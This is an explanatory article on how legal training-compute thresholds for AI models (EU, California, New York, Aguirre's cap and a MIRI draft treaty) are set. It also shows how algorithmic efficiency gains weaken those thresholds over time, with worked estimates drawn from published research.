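# Keeping training-compute thresholds meaningful as algorithms become more efficient

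## What is a training-compute threshold, and where have the lines been drawn?

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. A developer who uses more than that to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model either breaks the law or takes on duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union, California and New York have written such thresholds into statutes, and proposals for an international halt to advanced AI also use them. These thresholds all rely on the fact that models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. But researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year.

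### Counting operations

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts little by little as the model works through its training data. Each adjustment takes multiplications and additions of numbers with a fractional part. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole of training is the model's training compute. Speed has a similar-looking unit, FLOP/s, for operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, keep the two apart with an example. An NVIDIA A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week of running comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and a developer multiplies that by the number of chips. (This assumes the chip's full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach.)

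Outsiders rarely know how many chips a company used or how well it used them, but they can often work from the design of the model instead. For language models the standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the rough number of operations per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

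DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because DeepSeek published both its parameter count and its training-token count. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and only those 37 billion count in the calculation. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly what 17,000 A100s could perform in a week at peak speed.

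The formula covers one training run. Developers usually go on to train the model further, on examples of good answers or by rewarding it for solving problems, and the rules differ on whether this later work counts. Heim and Koessler would leave it out. They argue that the known statistical laws relating compute to performance describe only the first, large run (pre-training), and that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the total. The largest addition they knew of was about 14 percent, excluding one small robotics model. Downstream users also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so somebody would have to keep recounting. By contrast, a recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's statute includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

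### Why compute, and for what

Regulators care about what a model can do, and they use the number of training operations as a proxy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI. They would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model, but they use compute instead because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training.

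By contrast, a developer can calculate the operation count from its plan for the training run. The California statute relies on this. Under the text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, listed as *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started a training run in which it intends to use enough compute. Heim and Koessler add that a third party, such as the firm renting out the chips, can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets, and that compute tracks cost, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. They also think the measure is hard to cheat, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold ordinarily gets a weaker model. They class better algorithms as gradual progress in the field, not as circumvention. That is a fair description of motive, but better algorithms can still leave a regulator with a threshold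 that no longer catches the models it was meant to cover.

Compute also depends on hardware that is hard to hide, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it across a border. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to produce. ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and only a few firms, including NVIDIA, design them. A government can therefore ask a small number of suppliers who could carry out a very large training run.

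A training-compute threshold can serve as a cap, above which training is prohibited, or as a trigger, above which training is allowed but brings duties. Setting the threshold in the wrong place has more serious consequences for a cap. A trigger set too low gives the developer of a harmless model unnecessary paperwork, whereas a cap set too low prevents the model from being built at all. If the threshold is too high, a trigger fails to warn the regulator, and a cap allows a dangerous model to be trained legally. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly as triggers. They want an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, and they argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safeguards a developer must finally adopt, because it is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. The statutes described below mostly follow that advice. Caps so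 far exist only in proposals, and their proponents have to justify relying more heavily on the same crude measure.

### Aguirre's cap of 10^27

In his March 2025 essay, Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that is at once highly general, highly autonomous and more capable than people. Jurisdictions that host AI systems would impose a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output, and another of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a model may run. He proposes the rate limit because he worries about systems that operate too quickly as well as systems that are too powerful. An NVIDIA H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the rate limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 of them. A cluster of that size would take about four months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Developers would also have to report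 any model above the much lower thresholds of 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

Aguirre explains his choice of 10^27 in a single note in the essay. It was more compute than had been used to train any AI system up to then, and he adds that a larger or smaller number might be justified once people better understand how capability scales with compute. The figure is therefore based on the largest training runs as of early 2025, not on an estimate of where danger begins, and Aguirre does not present it as one. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent general AI powerful enough to disrupt societies. He intends the cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and relies on strict liability for developers and a licensing system to deal with the rest.

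A cap also needs a rule for what counts toward the total, and Aguirre's is broader than any statute's. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define a "compute causal graph" that includes every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output. This covers training, fine-tuning and data preparation. If another AI model produced some of the data, the computation behind that model counts too, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change to the input.

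The rule matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^26 FLOP training a large model, then 3 × 10^26 FLOP training a small one on its outputs. Neither run reaches the cap of 10^27 FLOP, but Aguirre's rule adds the large model's compute to the small model's total, which puts the small model over the cap at 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Without such a rule, a developer could use a very large model to build a capable small one and report only the small amount of compute used in the final step.

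If a laboratory trains several models and people use their own judgment to discard some of them, the compute used on the discarded models does not count towards the total for the one they keep. A laboratory could therefore use far more than 10^27 FLOP on experiments in search of a better method and still lawfully train a model at the end. The wording appears to require that people make the choice. If software chose automatically, a different result in any trial could have changed the outcome, so the compute from every trial would seem to count.

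### MIRI's three thresholds

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 caps any training run at 10^24 FLOP and further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10^23 FLOP. A developer may train a new model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only after reporting the code and data to an international body and obtaining written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Chips can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so the draft closes a loophole by counting either the operations performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

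The lowest of the three levels is based on the hardware that individuals own. Sixteen H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, which is more than a hobbyist is likely to do by accident. The draft also allows no larger cluster than this outside monitored facilities. At full rated speed, such a cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the limit on training.

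The 10^23 FLOP level is a cap on further training of existing models, which a cap on new models would not cover. By the drafters' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these are free to download. A treaty cannot recall them, but inspectors could still prevent large modifications to them by enforcing the cap on further training.

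Scher and colleagues set the 10^24 threshold slightly below the compute of models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. They expect models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of the day, and they want a buffer against better algorithms. Their threshold is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's cap, and different guesses about how dangerous a given model is explain only part of the gap. Aguirre's cap would stop developers from going beyond the scale they had already reached. The MIRI draft is meant to stop capabilities from advancing at all, and a threshold above every existing model would leave room for years of improvement below it. The drafters also stress that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They argue that once someone has trained a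 dangerous model, governments would also have to control its everyday use, which is much more intrusive.

A limit below current practice has precedents in arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. The parallel is imperfect because a navy can count the ships it gives up, while a developer held at 10^24 FLOP gives up models that don't exist yet and whose value is unknown. To reduce that loss, the draft lets its technical body authorise exceptions, for instance for self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

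### The lines in law

The EU set its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51 of the AI Act (European Commission text as of July 2026), a general-purpose model above that level is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, a rationale closer to Aguirre's than to MIRI's. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose. That figure is combined with tests of what the model can generate, and a model above it may not count as general-purpose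 while one below it may, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order is no longer in force. A newer one, Executive Order 14409, instead uses a classified benchmarking process to determine which systems qualify as covered frontier models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

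The 10^26 threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish a transparency report for a new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same threshold. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models that developers had distilled from them, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, which brought it close to Aguirre's treatment of teacher models. In March 2026, an amendment replaced that definition with one that tracks "California's approach", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier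 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's definition does not mention a teacher model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the resulting threshold as more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, effective January 1, 2027.

The table puts the lines in order of size, with four models whose compute is public or estimated.

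| Training compute (FLOP) | Line or model | Kind | Effect or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft agreement | Trigger | Reporting, prior approval, monitoring |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft agreement | Cap | No further training of existing models above this |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Indicator | Suggests that a model is general-purpose |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft agreement | Cap | No training above this |
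| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | Model | Released December 2024 |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | Model | Released January 2025 |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | Model | Released August 2025 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Trigger | Presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^25 | Aguirre's proposal | Trigger | Reporting |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Model | Released July 2024 |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | Trigger | Rescinded |
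| 10^26 | California SB 53 | Trigger | Enacted September 2025 |
| 10^26 | New York RAISE Act | Trigger | Takes effect January 2027 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's proposal | Cap | No training above this |

### Where existing models stand

The DeepSeek and OpenAI figures are the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, and the DeepSeek figure agrees with the calculation above. The Llama figure comes from the same formula, using 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. All four models would be illegal to train under the MIRI draft but fall below the American triggers. Only Llama crosses the European one, although it is the oldest of the four.

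DeepSeek-R1 weakens Heim and Koessler's case for counting pre-training compute alone. DeepSeek made it by training the base version of V3 further, to reason through problems step by step. This further training seems to have added between a fifth and a third to the total compute, though the figures are too rounded to give a narrower range. That is a larger share than the 14 percent Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024.

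There is less evidence about how models compare with the higher thresholds. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement reports an estimate of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If the largest runs passed 10^25 in early 2023 and kept to that pace, they would have passed 10^26 in late 2024 and reached 10^27 around the middle of 2026. Aguirre's cap was above every model when he proposed it, but at that rate the largest current training runs may now exceed it. This extrapolation could easily be off by a year or more. Developers of closed models seldom release the parameter and token counts that the formula needs, so we can only guess where the largest closed models of 2026 fall relative to the two highest thresholds.

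## How does algorithmic progress weaken a fixed threshold?

A count of operations gives equal weight to an operation used in 2023 and one used in 2026. But the 2026 operation achieves more, because researchers have found network designs that learn more from the same training, better ways to adjust the parameters, and better training data.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the number of operations with the quality of the methods:

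effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency,

where efficiency equals 1 in a chosen base year. If methods have become three times as efficient since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25. A developer using base-year methods would have needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train an equally good model.

Calculating effective compute requires a measure of when two models are equally good, and Heim and Koessler find problems with each candidate. A model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as compute grows, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do in practice. Benchmark scores are closer to practical ability, but they can jump suddenly, and a developer could deliberately make a model underperform on the test. A developer also learns a model's effective compute only after training, and an outsider might need to see the company's secret methods to verify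 the figure. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators not to use effective compute for now, although companies can use it internally to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Effective compute is still useful for estimating how much algorithmic progress weakens a threshold set in ordinary FLOP.

### How far a cap drifts

Suppose that efficiency grows by the same factor, g, every year. After t years it has grown by g^t. A developer who trains right up to a cap of C operations then has an effective compute of

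C × g^t.

In other words, the cap now permits a model that would have needed C × g^t operations at the start. To keep the permitted capability where it was, a regulator has to choose a new cap that gives C again when multiplied by g^t. That cap is

C / g^t.

The table applies both formulas to Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. The three assumed rates cover a wide range because published estimates of the real rate differ greatly.

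| Assumed yearly factor g | Years | g^t | Unchanged cap permits what once needed (FLOP) | Cap that holds capability constant (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 5 | 243 | 2.4 × 10^29 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 6 | 3 | 216 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 5 | 7,776 | 7.8 × 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
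| 60 | 1 | 60 | 6 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 60 | 3 | 216,000 | 2.2 × 10^32 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 60 | 5 | 778 million | 7.8 × 10^35 | 1.3 × 10^18 |

Even at the lowest rate, the equivalent cap after five years is about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute of DeepSeek-R1. At a factor of 60 a year, it drops below 10^22 FLOP within three years, and the MIRI draft leaves runs of that size unregulated. After five years, one H100 could reach the cap in about 20 minutes, and no inspector could look for a run that small.

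Errors in the rate also compound. If a regulator lowers the cap by a factor of 3 each year when the true factor is 6, the cap is twice as high as it should be after one year and 32 times as high after five.

Starting with a lower cap delays the problem. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, developers held to the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would need a little over six years to match what a 10^27 FLOP run could have achieved at the start. They would need just under four years if efficiency rose 6-fold each year, and about 20 months if it rose 60-fold. Scher and colleagues recognise that models could keep improving in this way under their cap, so their draft restricts research as well as training.

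A fixed cap on training compute can still slow the growth of effective compute considerably, but it has less effect the faster algorithms improve. Without a cap, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year and rises a hundredfold in about 22 months. With a cap, only efficiency grows, so the same rise takes a little over four years. If efficiency instead grows sixtyfold a year, the cap only lengthens the time for a hundredfold rise from about 10 months to 13 or 14.

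These calculations assume that the cap doesn't affect the pace of research and that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones, but either assumption could be wrong.

### GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b

Two OpenAI models illustrate this drift. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its training compute. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates it at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for its training compute, a quarter of the GPT-4 estimate.

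The second estimate is easy to check. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, training took 2.1 million H100-hours. At a full 10^15 FLOP/s, that would be 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the run reached 40 percent of full speed, it used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^24 if OpenAI used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. GPT-4 therefore probably used three to seven times as much compute.

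The smaller run seems to have produced a model at least as good. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects, OpenAI reported 86.4 percent for GPT-4 at its release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 90.0 percent for the newer model at its highest reasoning setting, which makes it work through a problem at length before answering. On these figures, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers the older model but not the newer one, which scores higher.

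The scores for gpt-oss-120b come from its developer, OpenAI. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an outside evaluation, reports only 66 percent on MMLU, well below GPT-4. A lower reasoning setting could not explain the gap, since OpenAI measured 85.9 percent even at the lowest setting. The outside evaluation also found that gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model in the same family, scored higher than the larger one, at 69 percent. The study presents this as a challenge to the usual link between size and performance. A problem with the test set-up seems a simpler explanation, but the claim that gpt-oss-120b matches GPT-4 still depends on OpenAI's own numbers.

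More efficient training accounts for only part of the improvement. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b scores 67.1 percent at the lowest reasoning setting and 80.1 percent at the highest. The parameters are the same, so the extra 13 points come from computation at the time of answering, which a training threshold does not count. And if OpenAI trained the model partly on the outputs of larger models, Aguirre's accounting rule would add those models' compute to its total.

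A fourfold reduction in compute over 29 months is a factor of about 1.8 a year, less than the lowest rate in the table. This probably understates how far the compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen, because gpt-oss-120b scores higher than GPT-4 and OpenAI was not trying to find the smallest run that would equal it.

### Old capabilities spread while new ones appear

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach over time, so more developers, including smaller ones, can reach it. The performance effect is that the same spending buys better performance, so the largest spenders reach levels that nobody had reached before.

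Suppose three developers can train models with 10^27, 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP, and a capability requires 3 × 10^27 FLOP with base-year methods. All three use the same methods, which become three times as efficient each year. The largest developer reaches the capability after one year, the middle one after a little over three, and the smallest after a little over five. By then the largest has an effective compute of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, a hundred times what the capability required, so the smallest developer is still far behind it.

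Pilz and colleagues expect the real gap to be wider than this, because the biggest developers raise their spending fastest and increasingly keep their methods secret. The gap can narrow if a company publishes a model's parameters or someone steals them, because then nobody has to repeat the training.

A trigger meant to catch frontier models can still work despite the access effect. Its purpose is to give a regulator an early look at new capabilities, which generally appear first in the largest training runs, and those runs are still above the threshold. By the time a smaller developer reproduces a capability below the threshold, the regulator has already had the chance to examine it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, describe the interval before then as a critical period in which governments can prepare. For instance,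 a large developer might use its newest model to find and fix software weaknesses before less capable models can exploit them.

That tolerance has limits, because an early warning is worth less when no adequate defence can be prepared. Some capabilities favour the attacker, and Pilz and colleagues give biotechnology as a likely example. It may be hard to find a cure for a toxin, even with a better predictor of protein structures than the one used to design it.

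A cap is harder to keep effective, because it is supposed to stop anyone from building a dangerous capability. The performance effect undermines it because the best-funded developers can stay at the cap and still produce a more capable model each year. One of those models may eventually have the capability that the cap was meant to prevent, and training it would be legal. The access effect then allows developers to reach the same capability with much less compute than the cap permits. It also helps anyone who wants to break the law, because a secret training run is easier to hide when it needs fewer chips.

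A cap also weakens the defensive advantage that the trigger relies on. The largest developers stay ahead partly by using more compute than everyone else. Under a cap, they have to stop at C, while smaller developers can keep growing until they reach it too. The leaders' only remaining advantages are then better methods, better data and any extra compute they can use to run their models. Holding back the strongest developers is the purpose of a cap, but it may also leave their defensive tools less far ahead of the models they have to defend against.

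The table cannot show when any of this becomes dangerous. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as its error on test data, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world. Performance improves gradually, but capabilities can appear abruptly. A fixed cap could allow gradually better performance for several years with little visible effect, then let through a model with a serious new ability.

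### Cheaper chips are a separate pressure

Pilz and colleagues define both effects in terms of money, so each combines better algorithms with cheaper hardware. In their main example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. They report that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, which accounts for a factor of 4 over that period, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task every nine months, which accounts for a factor of about 40. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 160, close to the actual fall in cost.

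Cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms affect a threshold differently. As Heim and Koessler point out, cheaper chips do not change how many operations a given capability requires. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP is no more dangerous because the chips were cheap, but more developers can afford to train one, so the regulator has more companies above the threshold to supervise. Heim and Koessler suspect that the EU's AI Act conflates the two, because it lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for changing its threshold without making this distinction.

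Under a cap, cheaper hardware produces only the access effect. A developer already at 10^27 FLOP cannot use the savings to train a larger model, so it can improve performance only through better methods.

Algorithmic progress reduces the cost of matching a given model much faster than falling hardware prices do. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the 100,000 chips that could perform 10^27 FLOP in four months would cost roughly $3 billion. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two years, equally powerful hardware will cost about $800 million after four years. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, a developer will then need only 1/81 as many operations to match the model that 10^27 FLOP could produce at the start. The hardware to perform them in four months would cost less than $10 million.

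### Aguirre's warning

Aguirre acknowledges that better hardware and better algorithms would both cause problems for his own proposal. As hardware improves, he writes, his rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters and perhaps eventually to single chips. As algorithms improve, governments might need a lower limit, or the amount of compute might become "largely irrelevant", in which case they would have to regulate AI by its risks or capabilities instead.

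Aguirre notes in a footnote that image recognition has needed 2.5 times less computation each year for the same performance, which is equivalent to the nine-month halving. If the most capable AI systems improved at that rate, he writes, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". His evidence comes from a narrow kind of AI, and his conclusion is conditional. But even this rate, which is lower than any in the table, would make his cap obsolete fairly quickly. After five years, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 10^27 to about 10^25 FLOP to hold capability constant, and 10^25 is the level at which Aguirre now asks developers only to report their models.

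He therefore describes 10^27 as a starting value, "adjustable as appropriate", and expects compute caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade. He argues that even a limit that works only for a short time would give governments time and some control over how AI develops. At the image-recognition rate, the effective compute allowed under an unadjusted cap would grow tenfold about every two and a half years.

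## How is algorithmic progress measured, and what rates have been found?

Researchers first measured algorithmic progress in image recognition, the field behind Aguirre's figure of 2.5 times a year. The field suited this work because nearly everyone in it had tested their networks for years on ImageNet, the same collection of labelled photographs. One way to measure progress is to retrain old and new designs to the same score and count the operations each needs. Another is to gather published results and fit a statistical model that separates the effects of better methods and more compute. Most later work on language models takes the statistical approach.

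### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI measured progress by retraining models to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. Their copy of AlexNet put the right label among its first five guesses for 79.1 percent of the test pictures. They trained a series of newer designs, mostly from public code, until each matched that score, then compared how many operations each had needed. The best design of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as many operations per pass, a 44-fold saving in seven years. The compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy had halved about every 16 months, falling by a factor of 1.7 a year.

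This saving needs no extrapolation, because the newer networks reached the old score with less compute, but it does depend on details of the set-up. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Changing how quickly the parameter adjustments shrank during training often raised a design's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The method also cannot measure progress on tasks AlexNet could not do, because there is no 2012 score to match. It leaves out gains from better data too, because every design learned from the same pictures.

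Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected published results for more than a hundred vision models. In their statistical model, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, both of which can grow through larger inputs or with the passage of time. If a 2020 network is more accurate than its compute and number of training images would predict, they attribute the difference to its date and count it as algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 25 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.5 per year (range 1.4 to 8).

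The range is wide partly because Erdil and Besiroglu had so little data. Quite different parameter values fitted the results about equally well, and they had to add prior assumptions to steer the fit away from implausible values. They also assumed a constant pace of progress because they had too few early models to test anything else. They think the earlier estimate was slower partly because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target.

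Today's thresholds mainly concern language models, so both results are now of mostly historical interest. The statistical method carried over to text almost unchanged.

### A scaling law with the date in it

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered results for more than 400 language models from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, had the date, parameter count, amount of training data and test score that the analysis needed. The score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token in a set of Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

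They started from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model could not avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from limited model size, which shrinks as N grows, and the third is the error from limited data, which shrinks as D grows.

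This law contains no date, so it treats a token processed in 2014 like one processed in 2023. To bring in better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow each year:

N_eff = N × e^(a × years), and D_eff = D × e^(b × years),

where "years" is the time since a base year, and a and b are the rates of progress that the fit has to find. (The letters are simplified from the paper's.) A model with a billion parameters then behaves like a somewhat larger one from the base year. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows each year by the product of the two yearly factors.

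A computer searches for the values that bring the predicted losses closest to the published ones. With the fitted values, doubling the training data shrinks the data term by about 2.7 percent, while a year of better methods shrinks it by about 3.5 percent if the amount of data stays the same. A year of better methods is therefore worth about 1.3 doublings of the data, or a factor of 2.46. Doubling the parameters shrinks the parameter term by 4.6 percent, but a year shrinks it by only 0.4 percent, equivalent to increasing the parameters by a factor of 1.06. Multiplying 2.46 by 1.06 gives a combined factor of 2.6 per year.

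Suppose a developer in the base year trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. One year later, according to the fit, a model with 0.94 billion parameters and 8.1 billion tokens reaches the same loss. That takes 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or 2.6 times less. After three years the same loss takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 18 times less than at the start.

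The published rate is slightly faster than the one in this example because it is the median from refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95 percent interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). This means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3.

### How far the fit can be trusted

The example's split between parameters and data is unreliable because neither yearly rate is significantly different from zero. When resampling raises one rate, it tends to lower the other, so the errors partly cancel and the total is less uncertain. Ho and colleagues also tested about 90 versions of the statistical model on how well they predicted data points left out of the fitting. Pooling the ten best gives a halving time of 7.8 months, close to the main result, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to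 17.6 months.

A simpler check is to find later models that matched the loss of three well-known ones and compare the compute directly. By this measure, the compute needed to reach the same loss halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2, 6.9 for Gopher and 14.9 for Megatron-LM. These halving times are of the same order of magnitude as the statistical estimate, though each comparison uses only a few models.

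A harder problem is that the newest models in the data also tend to be the largest, which provides little basis for separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute. Newer models also process longer stretches of text at once, which lowers their loss. By a rough calculation, the yearly gain from this could be 10 to 60 percent as large as the gain the study attributes to algorithmic progress. The method also cannot distinguish better learning algorithms from cleaner training text. This last limitation hardly matters for a threshold, since either improvement lets a developer do more with the permitted compute.

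"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" extrapolates that, between 2014 and 2023, better methods improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. The paper's data doesn't show a saving of even 10,000-fold, because observing one directly would have required training a 2014 design with an enormous amount of compute, which nobody did. The paper also warns that some methods help more at one scale than another, so it may be impossible to shrink a modern model by the full factor and keep its performance.

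Anson Ho, one of the study's joint first authors, has since become more doubtful about the number. In Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he describes Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 model assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. This assumption is clearly false and could bias the estimate a long way in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year, although the central estimate is still about 3.

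### The transformer's share

Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect of the transformer, the largest single improvement of the period. This network design from 2017 became standard for language models, replacing recurrent networks, which read text one token after another. The researchers added a constant to their statistical model that scales down the loss of the 103 transformers in the data, relative to the 127 other models, and estimated its size by fitting the statistical model to the data.

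The transformer lowered the loss by about 4.6 percent. Because loss falls very slowly as compute grows, a developer using an older design at 10^25 FLOP would have needed about 7.2 times as much compute to get the same benefit (95 percent interval: 3.3 to 45.7). The data include few long-text tests, on which transformers do particularly well, so this estimate could be too low for present uses.

Hernandez and Brown had earlier found a much larger gain in machine translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system using 61 times less compute. Their comparison includes every other improvement made in those three years and concerns a different task. The two figures do not really conflict, but the measured gain depends heavily on what is compared.

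A 7.2-fold gain equals about two years of progress at the study's average pace. Yearly rates are therefore averages of progress that can be quite uneven. If an idea as good as the transformer spread through the industry within a year, a regulator who lowered a cap threefold each year would fall well behind algorithmic progress, and might not know it until researchers had enough new models to measure.

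### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

Benchmark scores reflect practical ability better than text prediction does, but models usually approach full marks on a new test within a year or two, so no single benchmark can track progress over a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the work.

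Their method gives each model a single number for its capability, C, and each benchmark a number for its difficulty, D. It predicts the score as

score = σ(s × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent and s sets how steeply a particular benchmark's scores climb. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If one model has taken an easy test and a middling one, and another has taken the middling test and a hard one, the shared test links all of them. With 1,324 scores from 179 models, there are enough such links to place everything on the same scale.

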